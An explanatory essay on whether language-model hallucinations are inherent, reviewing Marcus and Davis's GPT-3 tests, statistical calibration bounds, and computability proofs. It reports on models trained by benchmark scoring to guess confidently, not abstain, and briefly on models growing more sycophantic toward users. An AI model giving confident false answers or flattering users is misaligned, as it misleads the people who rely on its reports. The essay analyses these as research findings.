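# Are hallucinations inherent to large language models?

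## What Marcus and Davis claimed, and what "inherent" can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. A model may cite a court ruling that doesn't exist, or give a wrong birthday for a real person in the same tone as a correct one. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination, though some prefer the term "confabulation". For years people have argued over whether hallucinations are a defect that engineers will eventually remove or are inherent to the technology.

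Developers make these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a large body of text through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false, so the model is trained on false sentences in the same way as true ones. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, called the prompt. Because the model outputs only probabilities, the software running it has to choose each word. At "temperature 0" the software always chooses the most probable word, while at higher temperatures it sometimes chooses a less probable one, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations.

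Next, in post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of good answers. They often also have people or other programs grade its output and shift the parameters toward whatever scored well, which is a form of reinforcement learning. The resulting model answers questions, whereas a base model would only continue a text. It can also abstain by saying "I don't know" or refusing to answer, and an abstention is not a hallucination. How often a model abstains depends a good deal on what its developers reward. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame training and test procedures that favour guessing over admitting uncertainty.

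### Six prompts for GPT-3

In August 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there, published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. The essay is an early case for the view that large language models inherently produce falsehoods, although its subject is slightly different. GPT-3 was then OpenAI's new base model, with 175 billion parameters, and was getting heavy press coverage. OpenAI had put off Marcus and Davis's repeated requests for access, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them, and they printed six in the essay.

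In one example, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, a bad cold keeps you from smelling it, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis pointed out that the web has many cranberry-grape recipes and that Ocean Spray sells the mixture. Their explanation was that a phrase of this kind often follows sentences like the ones in the story.

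The full list of 157 tests, which Marcus and Davis (2020) put online as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, gives that explanation some support. They had run the same story with other liquids. In GPT-3's continuations at temperature 0, the drinker ended up in hospital after drinking bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, but died after drinking grape juice. The continuations seem to follow the shape of the story, with the liquid making little difference. The same explanation would then apply to the three hospital endings, which Marcus and Davis scored as successes.

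In another prompt, you are giving a small dinner party and want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, you remove the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. Tipping the table on its side or taking off its legs would usually work. Nobody removes a door by sawing it, and a table saw can't cut a standing door because its blade sits in a workbench. The essay showed only this continuation, generated at temperature 0. At the other setting Summers-Stay used, GPT-3 continued the same sentence by advising you to take the table apart, and the authors marked that a success.

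The other four prompts concerned a lawyer whose only clean suit is a bathing suit, a present for a boy who already has one, clothes at the dry cleaner's, and lemonade stirred with a cigarette. The output for the lemonade prompt ended up describing the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, "a major cremation provider with 145 locations". The association is actually a trade body, and this is the only one of the six outputs that looks like a hallucination in today's sense. Marcus and Davis were testing common sense. None of their prompts asked for a name, a date or a reference, and the word "hallucination" does not appear in their essay.

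The tests are a poor measure of how often GPT-3 failed, as Marcus and Davis acknowledged. They designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it handled well. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless".

They also reported a success that fit poorly with their argument. When the juice story came after an introduction explaining that some of the actions in the questions have serious consequences and others are fine, and GPT-3 had to choose between "dangerous mixture" and "safe mixture", it picked the safe one. They wrote that an optimist would conclude that GPT-3 had the knowledge and the language merely got in the way. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right response. This is a fair reply from a user's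 point of view, because a result that depends on the phrasing is of little use to someone who doesn't already know what the result should be. But it concerns reliability and doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. If anything, the result is weak evidence that GPT-3 had some of the knowledge, since a random guess between two options would be right half the time.

### From word statistics to distrust

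The essay's larger claim rests less on the six prompts than on an argument about what such a system learns. One can set it out in four steps:

1. GPT-3 learns from text, and what it learns is how people use words in relation to other words.
2. Relations among words do not amount to a model of the world. GPT-3 can find every correlation that fits with grape juice being a drink and still not infer that it is one.
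3. A system without a model of the world has nothing to check a sentence against, so it produces what sounds right whether or not it is true.
4. More data therefore makes for more fluent language, and does not make for a system that anyone should trust.

Most of this is close to Marcus and Davis's own wording. The step about checking is closest to a remark they quote from Summers-Stay, who compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who, when he doesn't know something, "will just fake it". The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater later made the idea more precise in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They argued that "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, describes chatbots better than "hallucination" does.

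The first step describes the training objective fairly, but the argument moves rather quickly from there to what the model has learned by the end of training. A system can predict words more easily if it keeps track of what they are about. In one of Marcus and Davis's own prompts, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and the model has to supply the number of frogs. Over many such sentences, the most reliable way to predict the next word is to do the sum. Training on prediction alone might therefore produce an internal representation of the world, a patchy one, or none at all, and the objective doesn't determine which.

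Marcus and Davis inferred from GPT-3's mistakes that it had no model of the world. They wrote that it learns correlations between words "and nothing more". The mistakes show that any model it had was unreliable, but not that it had none, because a patchy model would produce mistakes too. Their essay quotes a passage from February 2020 in which Marcus had called the knowledge of such networks "spotty and pointillistic". That milder description is probably a better fit for a list of results with about as many successes as failures.

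A system with no worked-out model of the world could still have some indication of whether its answer is true, such as how much more probability it gives that answer than the alternatives. Experiments would be needed to show whether language models have usable signals of this kind, and the essay includes none that bear on the question.

### What happened to the prompts

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, accepted that GPT-3 had no idea how words relate to the world, but argued that its mistakes were linguistic and only happened to be factual errors too. He predicted that with ten times more data these mistakes would diminish, and the system would then make the sort of errors less educated people make.

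The first well-known test of that forecast came in June 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, ran the six printed prompts through a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6. In the new answers, the juice drinker took a sip to check whether the grape juice had ruined the taste, and the table's legs were removed. The lawyer still chose the bathing suit but had excuses ready for the judge, and that answer got half a point. Alexander described a cycle in which Marcus shows that a model fails at some trivial task, a bigger model does the task a year or two later, and Marcus finds another one. Alexander added that Marcus might still be right about a deeper limit, but that the examples weren't evidence of it.

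Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning nearly the whole set, 80 prompts at a single setting. They counted 40 successes, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. Bizarre answers had become much rarer. In the new answers, the table went through the doorway sideways, and the juice was "not going to taste great", an answer they marked as flawed. The frog answer was worse, with five frogs on the log instead of the correct seven GPT-3 had given in 2020. Davis and Marcus also criticised Alexander's method, arguing that someone who retests only old failures can find improvement but never decline.

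That criticism is sound. Their own set has a milder form of the same fault, since they had discarded the prompts that AI Dungeon handled well, which would tend to make any later model look better. Even so, the gain was only five points, which could easily be chance on 80 prompts. Their marking was strict, however. One answer about eating soup without a spoon failed only because one of its suggestions was to ask for a fork. Neither rerun isolates the effect in dispute, because the 2020 model was a base model and the 2022 model had gone through post-training. Any improvement may be due as much to people grading answers as to more text.

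New failures were easy to find. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) told the improved GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when the cow would be alive again. One answer was nine months, the time it takes for a new cow to be born. Davis described the collection as somewhat cherry-picked.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, got every prompt in Alexander's post right, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By then the prompts had been public for years and could have been in the training data, a possibility Marcus had already raised in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his 2022 reply to Alexander. Alexander had guarded against this in one part of his test, which used older prompts that GPT-2 had failed, by trying a similar example alongside each original. He found no sign that OpenAI had patched the particular cases.

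Memorised prompts are a poor explanation for the wider trend. Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* for the Russian outlet TechInsider, reported that Stanford researchers had retested weaknesses of language models described in earlier papers. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, but three had grown, including the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks.

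On errors of common sense, then, Downes had the better argument. It is less clear how far that argument applies to hallucination. Many texts imply that grape juice is harmless, and a model that makes better use of them will stop writing that people die from drinking it. But a stranger's birthday can be learned only from the few texts that mention it, and training on more text about other people doesn't help.

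### Marcus after the essay

Marcus dates his warning about hallucination to 2001, when he argued in *The Algebraic Mind* that the neural networks of the time couldn't properly distinguish individuals from kinds. This could lead to hallucination because a network that has learned a lot about people in general but very little about one person will tend to fill in the missing details with what is typical.

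In his 2022 reply to Alexander, Marcus stated most plainly what he thinks has not changed. He conceded that the probability of a correct answer had gone up for any given example, but he saw "zero qualitative change" because newer models had more data about how people use sequences of words and still no cognitive model of the world. He counted GPT-3's "troubles with truthiness" among the problems that others had since confirmed. He also offered to bet that he and Davis, given access to GPT-4, would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed.

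Marcus wrote in the same reply that language models on their own are "inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world", and added, "If that ever changes, I can retire." He did not present this inherent weakness as a theorem. When Alexander summarised him as holding that GPT's failures prove statistical AI is a dead end, Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that "prove" was not his word.

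The qualification "on their own" also matters because Marcus proposes a remedy. He wants neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit symbols, such as stored facts, variables, and rules that a program can apply and a person can inspect. Such a system would have the check that, according to the 2020 argument, language models lack. It could compare a sentence about someone's birthday with a stored record before printing it, or detect that it has no record. The check is only as good as the records, and nobody has written records for most of what people ask about. His example in 2022 was Jurassic-X, a hybrid from AI21 that corrected some errors its language model made alone, such as giving old information more weight than new. Marcus has also written that the approaches he hopes for have yet to be developed and will perhaps be hybrids.

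Marcus's view of the mainstream models hardly changed for some time. He told Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview for Communications of the ACM, that they had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In May 2025, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* reported that he still thought generative AI was too flawed to be transformative.

By November 2026 the technical claim had become more modest. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) writes mostly about falling share prices, the cost of training and the lack of profits. He repeats that the models lack reliability, and cites studies in which companies saw little return on their spending. He allows that there is an argument that things are improving, but replies that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being spent. In 2020, Marcus and Davis had denied that more data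 would lead to trustworthiness at all, whereas this argument is about the pace of improvement. Poor returns are also only an indirect measure of how often a model states falsehoods, since a company can fail to profit from an accurate system.

Two months earlier he had conceded more, although he counted it as a victory. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had worked through ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into unfamiliar puzzle environments, using a compact written record of each puzzle's state and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models, which he had championed for nearly a decade. He considered the robustness of this ability the key question and regretted that so little was known about how the system works.

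If Astra is a hybrid in Marcus's sense, the 2020 argument may be correct but no longer apply to the leading models. If Astra is a language model that learned to write its own symbols through further training, the limit he described was a limit of GPT-3 and similar models, and calling it inherent was a mistake. Marcus doesn't settle which is true in his post.

### Three readings of "inherent"

People mean different things when they call hallucinations inherent, and sometimes a single text contains two meanings. Illinois Institute of Technology's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* describes them as inevitable "even if their frequency can be reduced in the future". The title and the description are consistent, but a reader who sees only the title will infer a much stronger claim. It helps to distinguish three claims.

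- Some error always remains. For every language model there is at least one input that gets a false answer. A model that went wrong once in a billion answers would satisfy this, and so does every human expert.
- Errors stay frequent. On the questions that people ordinarily ask, a substantial share of answers stays false however much data and computing power developers add. This is a claim about rates, so it means little until someone specifies the questions and decides how to count abstentions.
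- Nothing in the model could reduce them. No internal state differs, in any usable way, between the case where the model's answer is true and the case where it is made up. Post-training would then have nothing to work with, and neither would an outside program that reads the model's internal states. A single reliable difference of this kind would refute the claim.

The three are largely independent. A model might have good internal signs of its own uncertainty and still hallucinate very often because its training rewarded guessing. Another might have no such signs but seldom be wrong about well-known subjects because its training text covers them thoroughly. Either model could fail on some contrived input.

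Marcus's position requires that errors stay frequent, at least in language models without symbolic parts. He and Davis concluded in 2020 that "you can never really trust what it says", and one bad answer in a billion would not justify that conclusion. They based it on the much stronger claim that the system contains nothing that distinguishes true from false. If models turn out to contain some such signal, errors might still stay frequent for another reason, but Marcus would need to argue that training cannot make use of the signal. A proof that every model makes some errors would not establish this.

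## The statistical argument: why models trained to predict text make up rare facts

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

On Marcus and Davis's account, the model lacks a picture of the world to check the date against. The statistical argument also starts from training on prediction, but it doesn't assume the model lacks one. A system could understand the world very well and still produce false birthdays, as long as it predicts text well and software prints its predictions as answers.

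### Calibration and facts seen once

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on. This is a modest standard, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day meets it without being useful.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied this idea to generated text. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability, on average. If real text often gives people's birthdays but the training data doesn't include one particular person's, the calibrated response is to spread the probability evenly over 365 dates. This is a sound forecast, but when the model generates one of those dates, that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

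A birthday is an arbitrary fact, which a model cannot work out from any rule or pattern. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because of the restaurant's reviews. They contrast it with 572 < 120523, which a model can get right without having seen it.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates how often new text will state a fact missing from a collection of text, even though nobody can count the missing facts. In a collection of 100 sentences about birthdays, for example, sixty might give Einstein's, twenty might cover ten other people twice each, and twenty might give the birthdays of people mentioned only once. If one sentence is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 don't contain its fact, because only the last twenty sentences state a fact that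 appears once. A new sentence from the same source is in much the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it will state a fact missing from the collection.

This figure is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact estimate. It is a share of sentences, not people, so it is 20% in the example even though 20 of the 31 people appear only once.

### A lower bound for base models

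Kalai and Vempala put the two ideas together. If a fifth of real statements on some subject concern facts absent from the training data, a calibrated model must put about a fifth of its probability on statements it has not seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of their theorem, the following holds for any learning method with a probability of at least 99%:

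hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when the training set is large and there are many ways to be wrong.

Most of the premises favour the model. The training documents contain no errors and at most one fact each, the world doesn't change, and the model writes without a prompt. Dropping any of these would probably lead the model to make up more facts. But one premise works against the model, which is that all the statements missing from the training data are about equally likely to be true. Real facts are often easier to guess than that. Someone's college, for example, is a clue to their home town. Kalai and Vempala allow some departure from this premise, but the bound is then weaker.

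The theorem gives no reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that follow rules or appear repeatedly in the training data. It doesn't cover the notorious problem of made-up references to articles and books, because publications usually appear in several places, such as the author's web page and various indexes. Kalai and Vempala write that the result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", since post-training can reduce hallucination while making the model less calibrated.

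More data may not help much with the facts the theorem covers. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. So the theorem supports Marcus and Davis's doubts about scale, but only for base models and rare facts.

### Generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues (2025) derive the same kind of bound from a more general result, which allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid response. They start with a test in which the task is to label texts as valid or as errors. Half of the texts are valid, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

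Any base model can do this task. One counts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise as an error. Without prompts, the result is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid texts ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

The factor of two comes from the makeup of the test. Each erroneous text makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the model wrongly accepts one, it gives that text a probability above 1/E, so the text is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. The other kind of mistake is to reject a valid text, which happens when the model gives it a probability of 1/E or less. A calibrated model gives the texts at or below this threshold the same total probability as they have in real text. The valid texts among them are too few to account for more than a little of that probability, so the rest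 goes to errors.

So anything that makes it hard to judge whether text is valid also makes it hard to generate valid text, but some of these difficulties can be overcome. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting individual letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

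With arbitrary facts no better model would help. For a person missing from the training data, one can imagine that somebody drew the birthday at random after training had finished. This would make no difference to anything the model had learned, so it can only judge by chance. From this, Kalai and colleagues obtain a bound that again holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

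For birthdays, suppose there are N = 100 million training examples and the singleton rate is 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is about one and a half points. A perfectly calibrated base model must therefore give a false birthday in at least 18% of its responses, counting abstentions as responses. Each point of miscalibration lowers this bound by a point, so it reaches zero at 18 points. The bound also disappears in small data sets. With 100,000 examples, the third term alone is 33 points, which is more than the singleton rate.

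The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated procedure that gets every birthday in its training data right, abstains exactly as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate in the example would be about 20%. The procedure also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't eliminate these errors. A calibrated model abstains as often overall as the training text does, and still has to guess dates in its remaining responses about unfamiliar people.

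### Giving up calibration

The bound depends heavily on the miscalibration term, so it matters whether real base models are calibrated. Pretraining gives a reason to expect that they are. Suppose that 40% of real text consists of statements above the threshold, but the model gives these only 30% of its probability. Scaling up their probabilities slightly would improve the model's predictions by the measure that pretraining uses. Pretraining makes many small adjustments like this, so it should settle only where the two percentages match. The theorem requires only this weak form of calibration, at a single threshold.

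Post-training instead uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that score well with graders, which does not require the model's probabilities to match frequencies. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterward. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's charts but warn that their theorem concerns the calibration of generated text, which is different from calibration on multiple-choice questions.

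Losing this kind of calibration does little harm, since nobody needs a chatbot to state birthdays as often as obituaries do. Kalai and colleagues use this point against those who call hallucination inevitable. They include in that group Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, whose proof rests on computability. Kalai and colleagues' counterexample is a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does well-formed calculations, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly miscalibrated. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

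The counterexample refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. It is less reassuring about chatbots, because people ask them questions that aren't on any list.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model can't avoid hallucination just by not being calibrated. Hallucination depends instead on what they call innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that hallucinates must be innovating, since all the training data are true, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's two sets of assumptions, their bound shrinks as the training set grows, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem, but Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't shrink with more data.

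Their result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This rules out cases where a model correctly produces something outside its training data, such as the sum of two numbers it has never seen together. But the conclusion is hard to avoid for arbitrary facts. To avoid making them up, a model working from memory has to either repeat what it has seen or abstain, as the database does.

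### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

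They then deliberately made some models overconfident by counting a few training examples twice. In some cases, doing this to 312 of 5,000 examples halved the hallucination rate without changing the singleton rate.

The results on neural networks were more mixed. Miao and Kearns further trained four small networks on invented biographies. In T5-small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training, and hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In two versions of GPT-2, hallucination increased when the repetition came at the end of training and fell by 8 to 10% when it came at the start. GPT-2 is a small predecessor of the models behind today's chatbots, while T5 has a different design, so the 8 to 10% reduction is probably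 the more relevant figure.

Miao and Kearns say the benefit arises because probability shifts towards facts that the model has learned with confidence. They warn that such a model might bring up the repeated facts too often. In Das and Srivastava's terms, its hallucinations would decrease because it innovates less.

### Facts that appear many times

Models also make mistakes about facts that appear repeatedly in their training data, as with the references, and the singleton rate doesn't explain this. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation based on limited memory. Unlike Kalai and Vempala, they assume that the model has seen every fact and that anything it hasn't seen counts as false, so it only has to remember which statements it has seen.

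A model with unlimited memory could easily tell facts from falsehoods. Guo and Li proved that when memory is limited, and success is measured in the usual way for probability estimates, the best strategy is to give high confidence to every fact, no confidence to most falsehoods, and exactly the same confidence to the remaining falsehoods as to facts. One might instead have expected the model to forget some facts or become vaguely unsure of all of them.

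A Bloom filter, a standard way of storing a list compactly, behaves similarly. In effect, it keeps a short fingerprint of each item, so a falsehood that happens to match the stored fingerprints looks exactly like a fact.

The theorem shows that a model that must accept every fact and may wrongly accept a share ε of the falsehoods needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. For ε = 1% this is 6.6 bits, and each halving of ε adds one more bit. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so an ε of 1% would still leave three or four per person that look as certain as the right one.

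This result comes closer than the others to the claim that nothing in the model could reduce hallucination. When the model is as confident in some falsehoods as it is in facts, no confidence threshold can separate the two, and a stricter threshold only makes the model reject more truths. But these are only a fraction of all falsehoods, and the fraction shrinks as memory grows. Guo and Li point out that letting the model look facts up in an outside source gets around the limit. Their experiments, on small models trained on random strings and on larger ones tuned on book numbers, showed the predicted pattern. It is harder to know how limited memory is in a leading model. Guo and Li argue that arbitrary facts compete for space with grammar and reasoning, which improve prediction more, so the room left for these facts may be much smaller than the parameter count suggests.

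### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

If base models guess because of how they are trained, post-training should be able to teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame its limited success on the way people grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined use this scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

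They propose stating a confidence threshold t with each question. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would score 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because it would gain half a point on average. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3, which the 2025 preprint misprints as 2.

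Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some benchmarks already have them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty and that the main benchmarks should include such penalties, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in Nature in April, corrected the misprint, dropped the database example and added experiments. One experiment compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. When the prompt told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every time and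 was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

The main experiment tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, in GPT-5's case from 49% to 42%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated that abstaining would earn half a point, which gives the same incentive as a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score. On the penalty scale, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

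The experiment shows that whether such a safeguard looks worthwhile can depend on the choice of score. It doesn't test whether developers would train more cautious models if the benchmarks changed, which is the step in the argument that most needs evidence. Announcing the rules also didn't make the models careful enough by itself. With rewards equivalent to penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero on that scale without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

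## The computability argument: why every model must be wrong somewhere

The statistical bounds apply only to calibrated models. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued that language models will hallucinate whether or not they are calibrated, and whatever their architecture, training method, prompts or data. Their proof uses computability theory, the study of which problems a computer program can solve at all, given unlimited time and memory.

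### Models as functions

Xu and colleagues treat a model as a computable function, meaning a program that accepts any string of text, always finishes, and returns a string. They ignore how the program gets from input to output. They compare the model with a ground-truth function, which gives the one correct output for each input.

In this version of training, the model sees inputs paired with correct outputs. Each new example puts the model in a new state, which is a slightly different function. The model hallucinates if every one of these states differs from the ground truth on at least one input. By this definition, a model that ever reaches a state with no errors doesn't hallucinate, however many mistakes it made earlier. The setting also favors the model in other ways, since the examples contain no errors and training can go on for any finite time.

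### Constructing the truth

The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A table lists the models down the side and the questions along the top, with each model's answer to each question filled in. The proof then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer on the table's diagonal.

| | Capital of France? | 7 × 8? | Opposite of "hot"? |
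|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Paris** | 56 | cold |
| Model B | Paris | **56** | cold |
| Model C | Lyon | 54 | **cold** |
| Constructed truth | Lyon | 57 | dry |

In this constructed world, A is wrong about France, B about multiplication and C about the opposite of "hot", though C happens to be right about France. The same method works for an infinite list of models and questions. A program can carry it out by running each model on its assigned question and making a different answer the correct one.

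Theorem 1 states that for any collection of models that a program can list one after another, there is a computable ground truth on which every model in the collection hallucinates. Each training state has its own row in the table, so further training only moves a model to another row. Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in one such collection, the models whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

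Theorem 2 extends this to infinitely many errors per model. The true answer to the tenth question now has to differ from the answers in all of the first ten rows, the true answer to the eleventh from those in the first eleven, and so on. The model in row ten is therefore wrong on the tenth question and every later one.

Theorem 3 states that every computable model goes wrong infinitely often on some computable ground truth, which may differ from model to model. A model therefore can't eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work, since a model with a built-in check is also a computable model.

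Xu and colleagues also give an example that looks more natural, in which the model learns a ranking. After seeing how all the earlier items compare, it has to say which of two new items ranks higher. The order of two unfamiliar items is arbitrary, so a guess would normally be right half the time. But here, whoever constructs the ranking first checks the model's answer and then puts the two items in the opposite order.

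### Tests on lists and orderings

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues tested five models: Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. In one task, a model had to list every string of a given length made of the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each added letter, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than that must fail at some length. A model passed a length if at least one of its three attempts was correct. Llama 2 reached length 2, Llama 3 reached 3, GPT-3.5 reached 5, and both versions of GPT-4 reached 6. All five failed at length 7, which has 128 strings.

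This is weak support for the theorem. At length 30 the list has over a billion strings, which a person couldn't write out either. At length 7 it is only 896 characters, far fewer than the models could write, and a few lines of code can produce it. The models probably failed for a reason other than a limit on computation, such as losing their place in a repetitive list.

The second task used unfamiliar symbols to write the ordinary order of binary numbers, with b for 0, a for 1 and a dollar sign for "less than". After seeing examples, the models had to judge ten further statements without a mistake, and all five models failed. But this order is easy to compute, and nobody had constructed it to contradict the models.

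Xu and colleagues also asked the models to return the first, second or fifth character of a string, a task that some models can learn according to their theory. None of the five models could reliably find the fifth character in strings of 256 characters or more. Because the models failed on learnable tasks as well as supposedly impossible ones, the failures alone can't show that computability was the cause.

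### From a constructed world to the real one

Theorem 3 proves that for each model there is some truth it gets wrong, but not that the questions people ask have answers of that kind. Xu and colleagues argue that the result still applies because their formal world is part of the real one. In an e-mail to Scientific American for *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* (2024), they wrote that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". The table shows why this doesn't follow from the diagonal proof alone: some formal worlds, such as one in which 7 × 8 is 57, are not part of the real world.

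Their list of computationally hard tasks gives a better argument, because these tasks involve no made-up truth. One task is to decide whether one statement follows from another in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. No program can answer every such question correctly. As Imamura (2026) notes in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, this kind of result goes back to Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s. So any model that must always answer yes or no will get some of these questions wrong, and the older theorems show this more directly than the new one.

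Other tasks on the list are solvable but may take too long. One example is deciding whether some of a set of numbers add up to a given total, which is hard for large sets if, as most computer scientists believe, P ≠ NP. But this difficulty doesn't force a model to make up an answer, because a model that runs out of time could admit it.

Looking up a birthday takes almost no computation, but models still get birthdays wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that their proof appeared accurate but was too broad to explain why particular confabulations happen, and that models also hallucinate on simple requests.

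The theorem is also awkward support for Marcus, because it applies to every computer program that always finishes, including pocket calculators and neurosymbolic hybrids as well as GPT-3. Xu and colleagues reply that Theorem 3 does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, because such a model learns about the truth by means other than training examples. This is correct if the outside source reflects the truth in question, as a register of births does. The model's answers then depend on the truth, so one can't construct the truth after the answers are fixed. But a fixed database chosen in advance doesn't help, because the model and database together are just another program in the table.

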